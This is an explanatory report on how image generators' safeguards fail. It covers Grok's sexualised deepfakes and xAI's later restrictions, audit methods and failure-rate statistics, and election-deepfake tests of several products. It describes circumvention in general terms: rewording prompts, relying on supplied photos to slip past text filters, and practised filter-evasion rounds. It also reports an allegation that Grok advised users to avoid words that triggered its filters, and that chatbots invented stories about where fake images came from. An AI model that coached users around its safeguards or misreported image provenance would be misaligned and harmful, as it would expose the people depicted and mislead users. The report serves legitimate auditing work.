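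That makes the threat of suspension more useful, since people with established accounts have more to lose. CIR recommended that platforms monitor people who make many sexualised requests and apply extra checks to new accounts that do so. But the roughly 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 users, an average of fewer than three each. Suspending the most prolific users would have helped, but it could not have stopped abuse by thousands of people who each made only a few requests.

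### What the restrictions changed

On 9 January Grok began telling users of X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. The separate Grok app remained free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The number of Grok images on X then fell considerably. In AI Forensics' data, the share of images from verified users rose from 22% before the change to nearly 100% afterwards.

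Subscriptions make users easier to trace. CIR pointed out that banned users can't open another account as easily if they need billing details, although cryptocurrency payments weaken this advantage. But X still let paying customers make the same pictures, and many people thought the company was now charging for abuse.

On 14 January X went further, saying it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing (statement quoted in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). This applied to all users, including subscribers. X also blocked the generation of such images of real people on its network, but only in places "where it's illegal". The same day, Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow some nudity for imaginary adults but not real ones.

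AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. These dates suggest that xAI had begun adding safeguards before it announced them, though the switch to paying users may also have changed what people asked for. Either way, xAI could reduce this kind of abuse within days once it decided to.

The new limits had obvious gaps. The New York Times found that Grok now ignored most requests for the kind of edit named in X's announcement, but still made pictures of people in slightly less revealing clothing. A reporter for The Verge found that it would still undress men. When he tested it on photos of himself, it worked for free in the app, on the website and in the chat window on X, and the website didn't require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without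 their consent, still undresses men*.

The limits were weakest outside X's public posts. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it involving people who appeared to be minors. The brief doesn't explain how AI Forensics chose the conversations, so the proportion may not be typical of Grok's users. But the conversations show that the app and website could produce far more explicit pictures than those Grok was posting on X.

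### Nine reporters and their own photos

The most informative test of Grok's new restrictions was Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), in which nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave the chatbot photos of themselves and each other fully clothed. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, and made up stories in which the person pictured had not consented. The Irish Examiner published the results in *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

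Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%. With so few prompts, the difference could easily be due to chance, and xAI didn't answer questions about whether it had changed anything between the rounds.

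In this test, the reporters told Grok that the person in the photo had not consented, so it didn't have to guess. They also asked openly for what they wanted, without disguising it in innocent words. A chat model that took account of the whole message had enough information to refuse.

Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to three rivals, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused to produce an image. This is strong evidence that a consumer product could block such requests with the technology available in January 2026. It doesn't show how well the rivals would have blocked disguised requests from a determined user.

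Grok was also inconsistent when it did not comply. It responded that a request was inappropriate in only seven cases. At other times it returned an error, gave no answer or generated an image of a different person. Showing a different person protected the person in the photo, but the reporters couldn't tell whether a safeguard had caused this or the model had just edited the photo badly.

The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so their test did not measure how often Grok produced those. xAI did not answer detailed questions about the test and repeatedly sent the reporters the message "Legacy Media Lies".

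### Rewording after the restrictions

NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reports that by April the number of sexualised fakes on X had apparently fallen a great deal since January, and that Grok was turning down or ignoring many public requests. The reporters still found dozens of examples from the previous month with a simple search on X. Many showed actors and pop stars. None of the women were naked, and none appeared to be minors.

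Grok no longer accepted the direct requests that had worked in January, so users were now changing how they asked. This is much closer to what happened with Image Creator, where similar prompts still worked after one was blocked. The new methods included rewording, but some users got their results through the photos they supplied, which a filter that read only the text would miss.

X said that xAI had "extensive safeguards", including prompt filters, continuous monitoring of public posts, frequent model updates and real-time analysis of attempts to evade its limits. Most of the images NBC had found disappeared from X after the reporters contacted xAI. The monitoring had apparently missed pictures that journalists could find with X's own search box.

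In June WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) described a similar problem on Grok's website. WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to pictures and videos made with Grok Imagine and found dozens to sexualised content. Some showed celebrities without their consent, and the people depicted included at least one politician, the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some of the material was much more explicit than what NBC had found on X.

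The pages did not show when users made the images, so some may have predated the restrictions. But people had shared some of the links on X only days earlier, which means Grok's site was still hosting the material in June. WIRED probably saw only a small part of what users were making, because Grok Imagine does not appear to publish creations by default. After WIRED contacted xAI and X, the explicit images it had found on the site became unavailable.

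Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told WIRED that the companies had "still not done a sufficient job" of bringing Grok up to the standard of other mainstream tools. Canada's privacy commissioner was also unconvinced that month, having seen no evidence that the new limits worked, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026).

### The dispute over circumvention

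By November xAI had become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok's images on 23 November, and New Mexico on 1 December. On the day of the first two lawsuits, X's safety team blamed users who had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards".

The full statement, quoted in Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026), dealt mainly with sexual material involving children. Some people did look for ways around Grok's limits to make such material, as CIR found in January. But these workarounds can't explain the millions of sexualised images on X, or why Grok complied when Reuters told it the subject had not consented. X also said it had "acted promptly" to tighten protections, which are now designed to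 refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people.

Virginia's investigators tested Grok shortly before the state sued and found its moderation inconsistent. They also allege that Grok advised users to avoid the words that triggered its filters, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026). If so, Grok was helping people reword requests that its own safeguards had blocked. The allegation comes from a lawsuit that no court has decided, and the investigators' findings don't establish how often Grok gave such advice or how many forbidden images it was still making when they tested it.

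## How is the failure of a safeguard measured?

Virginia's findings about Grok, even if a court accepts them, don't show how often the safeguards failed. To measure that, a tester needs a planned set of requests, a rule for scoring each result and enough attempts to limit the effect of chance. Auditors make these choices differently, so two audits can report very different failure rates for the same product.

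### Three measures

The block rate is the easiest figure to collect, because a tester only has to record whether the service returned a picture or refused:

block rate = requests blocked / all requests sent

A high block rate can be good or bad, depending on the requests. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked from July to September 2025 how often text models refused material from Wikipedia articles. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time, most often over articles about American political figures, and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Few encyclopedia articles break a content policy, so the lower rate is probably better.

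The failure rate counts only forbidden requests and looks at what came out:

failure rate = forbidden requests that end in a forbidden picture / all forbidden requests sent

Measuring the failure rate takes more work than measuring the block rate, because someone has to judge the pictures. A tester can't subtract the block rate from 100%, since a generator may accept a forbidden request and draw something harmless. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, DALL·E 3 refused 57.2% of harmful prompts through the API and drew a harmless picture for another 10.2%, so its failure rate was 32.6%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 blocked only 3.0% of the same prompts, but its failure rate was 80.5% rather than the 97% that subtraction would give.

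Neither rate shows whether rewording a request changes the result. For that, a tester sends pairs of prompts that ask for the same picture in different words:

paraphrase agreement = pairs with both versions blocked / pairs with at least one version blocked

A score of 100% means the wording made no difference to what the service blocked. The formula leaves out pairs in which both versions got through, because otherwise a service that blocks almost nothing would score close to 100%. The score measures only consistency, so a filter that refused every request would score 100%.

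### Which requests, and how many tries

In OpenAI's April 2026 test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, 0.9% of the images broke the rules and got past the safeguards. In September, OpenAI used the same product as the baseline in a test of its next release, and the figure was 1.64%. The safeguards may have changed in between, but a harder set of prompts would be enough to explain the difference. The average also depends on the mix of subjects. In the September test, Images 2.0 let through 0.36% of the prompts about hate and 2.45% of those about wrongdoing, so a larger share of prompts about wrongdoing would have raised the average.

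OpenAI wrote these prompts to provoke violations, and most users don't ask for anything forbidden, so the 0.9% doesn't apply to the billions of images that people make each week with OpenAI's models.

The same prompt can also produce different results on different tries, partly because the generator starts from random noise. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) points out that in systems that rewrite prompts, the rewriter also produces a new text for every image.

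A tester who makes several pictures from each prompt can report the share of pictures that are forbidden or the share of prompts that produced at least one forbidden picture. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which makes ten pictures for each of 4,703 prompts, gives a formula for the share of prompts:

share of prompts that fail = (1/N) × Σ max(bᵢ₁, …, bᵢₖ)

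N is the number of prompts, and K is the number of pictures per prompt. Each b is 1 if its picture is forbidden and 0 otherwise, so the maximum for a prompt is 1 if any of its pictures is forbidden.

Suppose a tester makes ten pictures from each of 100 prompts. If every prompt produces one forbidden picture, 10% of the pictures are forbidden, but the safeguard fails on 100% of the prompts. If ten prompts produce only forbidden pictures and the other 90 produce none, both figures are 10%. A service with the first result would give almost any persistent user what they wanted, while one with the second would stop most users however often they tried.

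A single try per prompt can't tell these two services apart. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of text models, found that testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. It recommends at least three tries per prompt for a benchmark and ten or more before deciding whether to release a model. Image generators may need more or fewer, but a single try is unreliable for them too.

### Who judges the picture

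People disagree about which pictures are harmful. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked people to rate the harmfulness of generated images from 0 to 4, and demographic groups' average ratings ranged from 0.77 to 1.2. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave higher average harm scores than men. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found that raters from varied backgrounds flagged images that experts had rated as safe but that reflected social biases.

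An audit of demeaning pictures could report too few failures if a small group of similar experts judged them all. The choice of judge probably matters less for explicit nudity or severe wounds, which are usually obvious from the picture alone.

Large tests mostly use software as the judge. Cheng and colleagues took a majority vote among three models from different companies. In April OpenAI used one automated grader and took the consensus of ten judgements per image. Ten judgements by one model reduce random errors but can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. If the grader misses the same forbidden pictures as the product's own filter, the test will count those pictures as successes for the filter.

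### Partial refusals

Some responses are neither a refusal nor what the user asked for. For text models, *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) counts a very short reply with a phrase such as "can't help" as a refusal. If a reply contains refusal language but also more than 200 characters of other content, the paper labels it "partial" and sends it to a second judge.

An image generator can respond to a forbidden request with an apology and a milder version of the scene, or draw a stranger in place of the person named. Suppose a service receives 100 forbidden requests, blocks 60, fulfils 15 as asked and produces altered pictures for the other 25. Its failure rate is 15% if the altered pictures count as safe and 40% if they don't.

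Whether an altered picture counts as a failure depends on the harm. If a user asks for a sexual picture of a colleague and gets one of an invented person, the picture doesn't harm the colleague. If a user asks for a politician with a severe neck wound and gets the same politician with less blood, as Fowler did with Image Creator, the safeguard has still failed. It's best to report altered pictures separately, so that readers can decide whether to count them.

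### The model or the finished product

OpenAI counts a request as safe if its model turns it into a permitted picture. It trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, in which the model reasons before it draws, to turn requests into permitted pictures. The April test shows how much that affects the figures.

| Mode | Forbidden pictures the model made | Share of those caught by the safeguards | Forbidden pictures left |
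|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 685 of 3,112 (22.0%) | 96.1% | 27 (0.9%) |
| Thinking | 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) | 87.5% | 58 (0.8%) |

Forbidden pictures would have reached a user at almost the same rate in thinking mode and standard mode. The safeguards missed a larger share of them in thinking mode (12.5%, compared with 3.9% in standard mode), but the model made far fewer of them in that mode.

The last column matters most to people who might appear in the pictures, while the first is more useful to developers who want to put different filters around the model. If auditors don't specify which column they measured, the failure rate they report could be 22% or less than 1%.

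Testers sometimes switch off part of the product. Cheng and colleagues told DALL·E 3 not to rewrite their prompts, which made its results easier to compare with those of other models. But DALL·E 3 did rewrite ordinary users' prompts, so the results may not match what those users experienced.

### Eight politicians over 18 weeks

In a study released in November 2025, Greene and colleagues at Princeton took the unusual step of sending the same requests to the same services repeatedly. From May to July 2024, their software collected headlines from 31 news sites, some reliable and some not. They chose 25 headlines for each of eight American politicians: Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Donald Trump, JD Vance, Tim Walz, Josh Shapiro, Mark Kelly and Andy Beshear.

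Some of the eight had not been in the news enough, so the researchers took headlines about their party's presidential candidate and changed the name. For example, a headline about a Harris rally in Wisconsin became one about a Walz rally. They made 54 of the 200 headlines this way, including all 25 about Walz.

GPT-4o then turned each headline into a description of a photograph, keeping the names and adding details about the setting and the people's expressions. It also reworded each description slightly without changing the meaning, which produced 200 pairs of prompts. From 4 August to 30 November, the researchers sent all 400 prompts every week to OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Stability AI's Stable Image Core and StarryAI, and recorded which ones each service blocked.

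| Service | Requests blocked | Block rate | Paraphrase agreement | Same decision on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,227 of 7,200 | 17.0% | 25% | 80% |
| Stability AI | 1,063 of 7,200 | 14.8% | 96% | 99% |
| StarryAI | 0 of 7,200 | 0% | none blocked | 100% |

OpenAI and Stability AI had similar averages but behaved very differently. OpenAI generally blocked between 15% and 20% of the prompts each week. Stability AI's rate jumped from less than 1% to about 64% in late October and stayed high until two weeks after the election. In the week of the jump, it blocked 96% of the prompts about people on the presidential tickets and 31.5% of those about the other four politicians. Testing Stability AI only once would have been misleading, because it allowed nearly everything in mid-October and blocked most of the prompts a week later.

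The two companies also blocked mostly different prompts. When at least one of them blocked a prompt in a given week, both did so 10% of the time. If each had blocked prompts at random at its own average rate, the figure would have been about 9%.

OpenAI's block rate understates how well it protects politicians, because the company also rewrote the prompts it accepted and removed the names from all but about 1% of them. Most of the exceptions used "Vance" as the first name of an unspecified man. A request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became a request for "a Caucasian male politician" on the campaign trail. The high similarity scores between the original and rewritten prompts therefore barely reflected the removal of Walz's name, which was the change that protected him.

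Greene and colleagues did not judge the pictures, so the study contains no failure rate. DALL·E 3 could have drawn a recognisable face without a name, and the other two services could have drawn a poor likeness of someone they were willing to depict. The researchers used each company's API, and OpenAI's results might have differed in ChatGPT.

A block rate of 17% is neither good nor bad by itself, because it isn't clear how many of the prompts a service should have blocked. Most described ordinary political scenes, such as a speech at a party dinner. A company that forbids realistic fake photos of politicians would want to refuse all of them, while one that permits harmless political pictures would want to accept most of them.

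### What the paraphrase test measured

Greene and colleagues write that when OpenAI blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked the other only 25% of the time, compared with 96% for Stability AI. Their other figures show that they divided the pairs with both versions blocked by the pairs with at least one blocked. For OpenAI, those figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 pairs:

- both versions blocked: 68
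- only one version blocked: 204
- neither version blocked: 728

Dividing 68 by 272 gives the published 25%. But those 272 pairs contain 340 blocked prompts, and 136 of these had a partner that was also blocked. So when OpenAI blocked one version of a prompt, it also blocked the other about 40% of the time. That is higher than the study's wording suggests, but a slight rephrasing still got a blocked request through in most cases.

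GPT-4o made these changes without trying to get past a filter, and both versions of a prompt kept the politician's name. Someone who rewords a request on purpose would probably get past the filter more often, so in that respect the test understates the problem.

The researchers think OpenAI's automatic rewriting probably caused the inconsistency, because it alters prompts before the model receives them. If a later check reads the rewritten text, two similar prompts could reach it in different forms. They can't confirm this because OpenAI doesn't disclose which of its checks blocked a request.

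OpenAI was also inconsistent when the wording stayed the same. About 82% of the prompts that it blocked at least once were blocked in fewer than half of the 18 weeks, and the most common number of blocks was one. Some of the disagreement between paraphrases must therefore come from random variation, but the study doesn't show how much. A tester could separate random variation from the effect of wording by sending the identical prompt twice on the same day and comparing how often the two results agree with how often the results for paraphrases agree. If agreement is equally low in both cases, the wording isn't responsible.

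Stability AI's 96% is less impressive than it sounds. Nearly all its blocks fell within about four weeks around the election, when it refused almost every prompt about the candidates. The two versions of a prompt named the same person, so a filter that only checked for "Trump" or "Harris" would treat them alike. It would score very well on this test but could still miss a prompt that described the person without the name.

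Across all three services, only three prompts were blocked in every week. OpenAI blocked one about Harris staging a coup against Biden, and Stability AI blocked two based on headlines that mentioned sex, though neither prompt asked for a sexual picture. These blocks look like reactions to particular words.

### How much 20 requests can show

Many audits are far smaller than this one. If a journalist sends 20 forbidden requests to a generator and gets 16 forbidden pictures, the failure rate is 80%, but another 20 requests of the same kind might easily have produced 13 or 18 failures.

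A 95% confidence interval shows how much chance could matter. If testers repeated an audit many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For small tests, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

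Here p is the failure rate found in the test, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 20, the interval is (0.896 ± 0.200) / 1.192, or roughly 58% to 92%. The journalist can say the safeguard fails on most requests like these, but not whether it fails on 60% or 90% of them.

More requests narrow the range, though slowly:

| Result | Failure rate | 95% interval |
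|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| 1,600 of 2,000 | 80% | 78% to 82% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |

The last row is a warning for companies. A generator that refuses all 20 test requests may still fail on one in ten.

The more familiar method takes p and adds or subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If a generator fails on all 20 requests, this gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues found that even with 100 test questions, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for tests with yes-or-no results.

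Comparing generators requires even more data. If one generator fails on 16 of 20 requests and another on 12 of 20, the 20-point gap could easily be due to chance. Sending both the same requests usually helps, because a difficult request is then difficult for both and affects the difference less.

These formulas assume that each request is independent. A tester learns less from 20 requests that use four wordings for each of five scenes than from requests for 20 different scenes, because a filter that misses one wording will often miss the others. The test CJR reported, of fifteen public figures at a protest, covered only one kind of scene. Greene and colleagues sent 7,200 requests to each service, but those requests came from 200 headlines. A formula that treated them as independent would put OpenAI's block rate between 16.2% and 17.9%, which is too narrow a range.

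No interval corrects for a biased choice of requests. If the journalist had picked 20 prompts that people on a forum already knew would work, the true rate for ordinary abusive requests could be far below 58%.

### Planned tests and pictures found in public

A planned test can produce a failure rate because it records refusals as well as failures. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories*, researchers wrote 40 prompts about the 2024 American election and tried each on four generators. The generators produced election disinformation in 41% of the 160 tests. Anyone who disagrees with that figure can examine the prompts, repeat the test or try the prompts on a new product.

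But researchers chose those 40 prompts, and nobody knows how often real users ask for anything similar. Getting a generator to produce a forbidden picture in a test doesn't show that anyone has been hurt by one. Tests can also miss methods that abusive users discover, because testers usually stop after a fixed number of attempts, a limit the users on 4chan didn't have.

Counts of pictures found in public, like those of Grok's posts on X, show what people made and, in many cases, whom they targeted. They can also show that the harm is large, which a test with 40 prompts cannot do.

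Counts of abusive pictures found online can't provide a failure rate, because refused requests leave no picture to count. If researchers find 1,000 abusive pictures, users might have sent 1,100 requests, of which the safeguards stopped about 9%, or 100,000 requests, of which they stopped 99%. A fall in the count could mean that the filters improved, that users lost interest, or that they moved to private channels where researchers can't see them.

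Companies have records of both the requests and the pictures, but they publish little of them. OpenAI said that in the month before the 2024 election it rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates (cited by Greene and colleagues). That figure shows heavy demand and an active safeguard, but to calculate a failure rate, outsiders would also need to know how many forbidden requests got through. OpenAI could estimate that number only by checking a sample of the pictures its filters had allowed.

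## Have newer releases refused more?

Since early 2024, several outside groups have tested how readily image generators make fake pictures of politicians and elections, with mixed results. Google and OpenAI now accept many requests for public figures that they refused in 2024, partly because both companies changed their rules. One group repeated its test in October 2026 and found a clear improvement at one of six companies.

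In nearly all these audits, the testers asked for pictures that might mislead voters, such as a candidate under arrest or a forged government memo. Few of those pictures would contain blood or bare skin. A company can tighten its rules on elections without changing its filter for injuries, so the results are a much better guide to political fakes than to the kind of picture McDuffie got from Image Creator.

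### Four generators in February 2024

In its election test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) gave the same 40 prompts to Midjourney, Image Creator, ChatGPT Plus (the paid version of ChatGPT) and Stability AI's DreamStudio. Half were for images of Joe Biden or Donald Trump in a compromising situation, and half were for images that looked like evidence of election fraud or voter intimidation.

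A picture counted as a failure if it matched the prompt and at least two of three reviewers thought it looked realistic and could mislead people. CCDH published percentages, which correspond to these numbers of failed prompts:

| Generator | Candidates (20 prompts) | Voting (20 prompts) | All 40 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 13 | 13 | 26 (65%) |
| Image Creator | 0 | 15 | 15 (38%) |
| DreamStudio | 6 | 8 | 14 (35%) |
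| ChatGPT Plus | 0 | 11 | 11 (28%) |
| All four | 19 of 80 (24%) | 47 of 80 (59%) | 66 of 160 (41%) |

The overall figure of 41% combines direct and reworded requests. Researchers first sent every prompt as written. They then spent a day practising common ways around filters, made five more attempts at each prompt and kept the best picture. A failure in either round counted, so a tester who tried each prompt only once might have reported a far lower figure.

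ChatGPT Plus made no realistic picture in the first round, so all 11 of its failures came only after some rewording. CCDH doesn't separate the rounds for the other three generators. DreamStudio rarely refused, so the testers presumably reworded its prompts mainly to get a better picture.

CCDH accuses the companies of failing to enforce their policies, but acknowledges that the misleading pictures of voting did not appear to violate those policies. Some showed only a very long queue outside a polling station. Both claims can be true, because such a picture breaks a rule against election disinformation only when somebody uses it to mislead people.

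The results for candidates are better evidence of how well real people are protected. Image Creator made an image of a wounded Biden for Fowler on 26 December, but two months later CCDH could not get a convincing picture of Biden or Trump from it. Microsoft may have tightened its safeguards after the Taylor Swift scandal in January. But CCDH's prompts were so different from McDuffie's that we can conclude little from the comparison.

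CCDH reports that ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked every picture of a candidate, but its appendix includes several pictures that ChatGPT made from prompts about Trump and Biden. The reviewers probably found these unrealistic or couldn't recognise the candidate. If so, some of the "blocks" were poor pictures rather than refusals.

Midjourney failed as often on prompts about candidates as on prompts about voting, and its ordinary users were already making similar pictures. By default, Midjourney showed users' images to all its paying subscribers on the chat platform Discord. CCDH searched there and found pictures of Trump being arrested and of Biden giving money to Israel's prime minister.

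### Blocked names and looser rules

When CCDH published its results, Midjourney was considering a ban on political pictures of both men. It later blocked all requests for images of them before the election, according to Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*.

A block on two names covers very little. NewsGuard, which rates news sites and keeps a database of false claims, tested three generators that year with 20 prompts based on false news stories. Midjourney still made pictures supporting the false story for 9 of the 20 prompts, compared with 2 for DALL·E and 16 for Grok.

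In January 2024, OpenAI announced that DALL·E would decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. But when AlgorithmWatch ran its test before the European election, Kayser-Bril found that two of the largest providers were not following safeguards they had recently announced.

The companies' rules then changed. In 2024, according to CJR, neither OpenAI nor Google allowed images of public figures. By October 2025, both ChatGPT and Gemini would generate images of at least some public figures at a protest.

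A generator may accept more requests because its company relaxed the rules or because it has become worse at enforcing them. Auditors can't tell which from refusals alone, and the difference may not matter much to a politician shown in a fake image.

### Thirty false claims

Google released Nano Banana Pro, a much more realistic image model, on 20 November 2025. Chomnalez and Rubinson tested it for NewsGuard within two weeks. They chose 30 false claims that had spread online in October and November, five each about health, American politics, European politics, the Middle East, Russian influence operations and well-known brands. They wrote a short prompt for each claim, based on the claim's wording.

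The model produced a convincing picture for all 30 prompts on the first attempt, without any rewording. Nine of the pictures depicted public figures, including Donald Trump and Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. Others showed fake news broadcasts, company logos and a graph with a false medical claim.

For three of the claims, the model added believable details that the prompt hadn't requested. One fake broadcast showed a real news presenter whom the testers hadn't named. Another picture included the name of a company's chief executive, though the prompt had mentioned only the job. A filter that checked those prompts for names would have found neither person's name.

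It is less clear how many of the 30 pictures broke Google's rules. Google forbids misleading claims about democratic processes or health when someone makes them "in order to deceive", but a teacher might want the same fake broadcast for a lesson on disinformation. NewsGuard sells services to AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in finding failures. Still, it published many of the pictures, and a product that rejects none of 30 such prompts clearly does little to screen for false claims. Google asked to see the images but did not comment on them.

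### The Brennan Center's repeated test

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six image generators in spring 2026 and ran the same prompts again in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes both rounds.

In the spring, all six generators produced convincing fakes. The images showed someone stuffing ballots into a drop box, a forged federal memo about ineligible voters and a raid on a voter registration drive. Lawrence Norden, who worked on the study, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that each tool had made "at least a decent number" of deceptive images. That isn't a failure rate, so it doesn't show which of the six did best.

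Chatbots did much better in writing. The center gave six of them false claims about rigged machines and mass voter fraud, and all six disputed the claims even when the testers pressed them. Most of these companies could therefore handle election falsehoods in text. The same caution didn't carry over to images, perhaps because a chatbot can be asked for a picture without being asked whether the story is true.

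#### Fast and slow modes

Many chatbots offer a fast mode that answers almost at once and a slower one that works through the request first. In the spring, ChatGPT's slower mode declined to make a fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security and offered a version marked as fictional instead. It refused to remove the label, but the fast mode removed it when the testers asked.

In OpenAI's April test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the filters around the model had made up for a similar difference between modes, but they evidently didn't for the memo. Users can choose the mode, so stricter behaviour in the slower one doesn't protect anyone if the fast one will complete the same request.

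By October OpenAI had closed this gap. The fast mode drew the memo as a cartoon, and the slower one refused the request outright.

#### What changed by October

Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that the Brennan Center found real improvements at only one company. Of the other five, two had made convincing fakes easier to create and three had changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

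| Generator | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes produced realistic fakes of election fraud | Consistently drew cartoons instead |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its pictures | Made more realistic pictures with no visible watermark, though an invisible one remained |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |

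Ahmed and Doyle's title overstates these results with the phrase "more willing than ever", since four of the six generators were either better or about the same. Meta AI did become more willing in at least one case, accepting a prompt that it had refused in April. ChatGPT became stricter, and the documented changes at Gemini concern how convincing its fakes were.

Generators often complied with most of a request and left out the incriminating detail. When asked for a scene of tampering with mail ballots, a generator from the company Runway replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Its safeguard would have failed a test that counted refusals but passed one that looked for false evidence of fraud. But the center then gave the picture to Gemini, which added the ballots on request, so Runway's safeguard didn't prevent the fake.

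The center also asked chatbots whether its fake pictures were real. Most answered wrongly, even about pictures they had generated themselves, and some made up stories about where the pictures came from. They failed again after a California law on identifying AI-made images took effect in August.

### Cartoons of fraud, fakes of candidates

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) confirms the change that the Brennan Center noticed. In an update on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, the company said it now drew cartoon-like illustrations when users asked for pictures that show election interference or might discourage voting. Such drawings allow social commentary, and people are less likely to mistake them for evidence. OpenAI still forbids using them to interfere with an election.

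NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), published about a week later, seems to contradict this. It reports that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups tested different things. OpenAI's cartoon rule covers interference with voting, such as a stolen ballot box, but does not mention embarrassing pictures of candidates. A generator could follow the rule by drawing every stolen ballot box as a cartoon and still make a realistic picture of a candidate doing something shameful.

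OpenAI's other election rules don't clearly fill that gap. The company prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, which would cover a campaign that produced hundreds of attack pictures but might not cover an individual who made a single fake. In 2024 it promised to decline requests for pictures of candidates. Its 2026 elections page contains no such promise, which is consistent with its decision to allow public figures.

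The groups may also have judged the pictures differently. A cartoon of a candidate taking a bribe still spreads the accusation, so a tester looking for false claims might count it as a failure, while one looking for fake photographs would not. Either explanation is compatible with the Brennan Center's result. OpenAI improved its safeguards for pictures about voting but may not have improved them for pictures of candidates.

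### Why these percentages don't form a trend

Several of these groups tested products from OpenAI, and it is tempting to put their figures in a row.

| Date | Tester | Pictures requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | CCDH | Compromised candidates, election fraud and voter intimidation | 28% of prompts produced a misleading picture |
| 2024 | NewsGuard | Scenes supporting false news stories | 10% produced |
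| October 2025 | CJR | Public figures at a protest | About half allowed |
| October 2026 | Ahmed | Election fraud | Cartoons only |
| October 2026 | NewsGuard | False claims about candidates | 80% produced |

The table can't show how much OpenAI's safeguards changed, because the testers changed the prompts along with the product. Comparing only the two NewsGuard figures would suggest that the safeguards had collapsed, while comparing CCDH's results on voting with Ahmed's would suggest that they had become excellent. Some of the change is surely real, since OpenAI started allowing public figures in 2025.

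The choice of prompts alone can make a large difference to the measured failure rate. Suppose a generator never changes, and fails on 10% of prompts about fraud and 80% of prompts about candidates. A test with 15 prompts about fraud and 5 about candidates would give a failure rate of 27.5%. A test the next year with 5 prompts about fraud and 15 about candidates would give 62.5%.

The number of attempts matters too. Midjourney failed on 65% of CCDH's prompts and 45% of NewsGuard's a few months later, but CCDH allowed five reworded attempts after the first. Chance could also explain much of the gap, since NewsGuard used only 20 prompts.

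Repeating the same prompts removes the biggest of these problems. The tester can list the requests that a product used to refuse and now accepts, such as the fake executive order with Meta AI, and those it used to accept and now refuses. This method also works when a company announces nothing, and it is how Greene and colleagues caught Stability AI's sudden change before the 2024 election.

A repeated test needs several tries per prompt and the same scoring rules and product modes as the first. If the first round used ChatGPT's fast mode and the second used the slow one, the tester might report an improvement that users of the fast mode would not see.

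Another difficulty is that companies read audits and may block only the prompts they contain. Microsoft blocked the requests that Shane Jones had publicised, while similar ones kept working. The Brennan Center contacted all the major AI companies on the day it released its study in August, two months before it repeated the test. OpenAI seems to have done more than patch particular prompts, since it describes a rule for a whole class of pictures. A tester could check by keeping some of the original prompts secret and using them only in the second round. If a product improved on the published prompts but not on the secret ones, the company had probably blocked little beyond the published prompts.

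### What election audits can't show about violence and nudity

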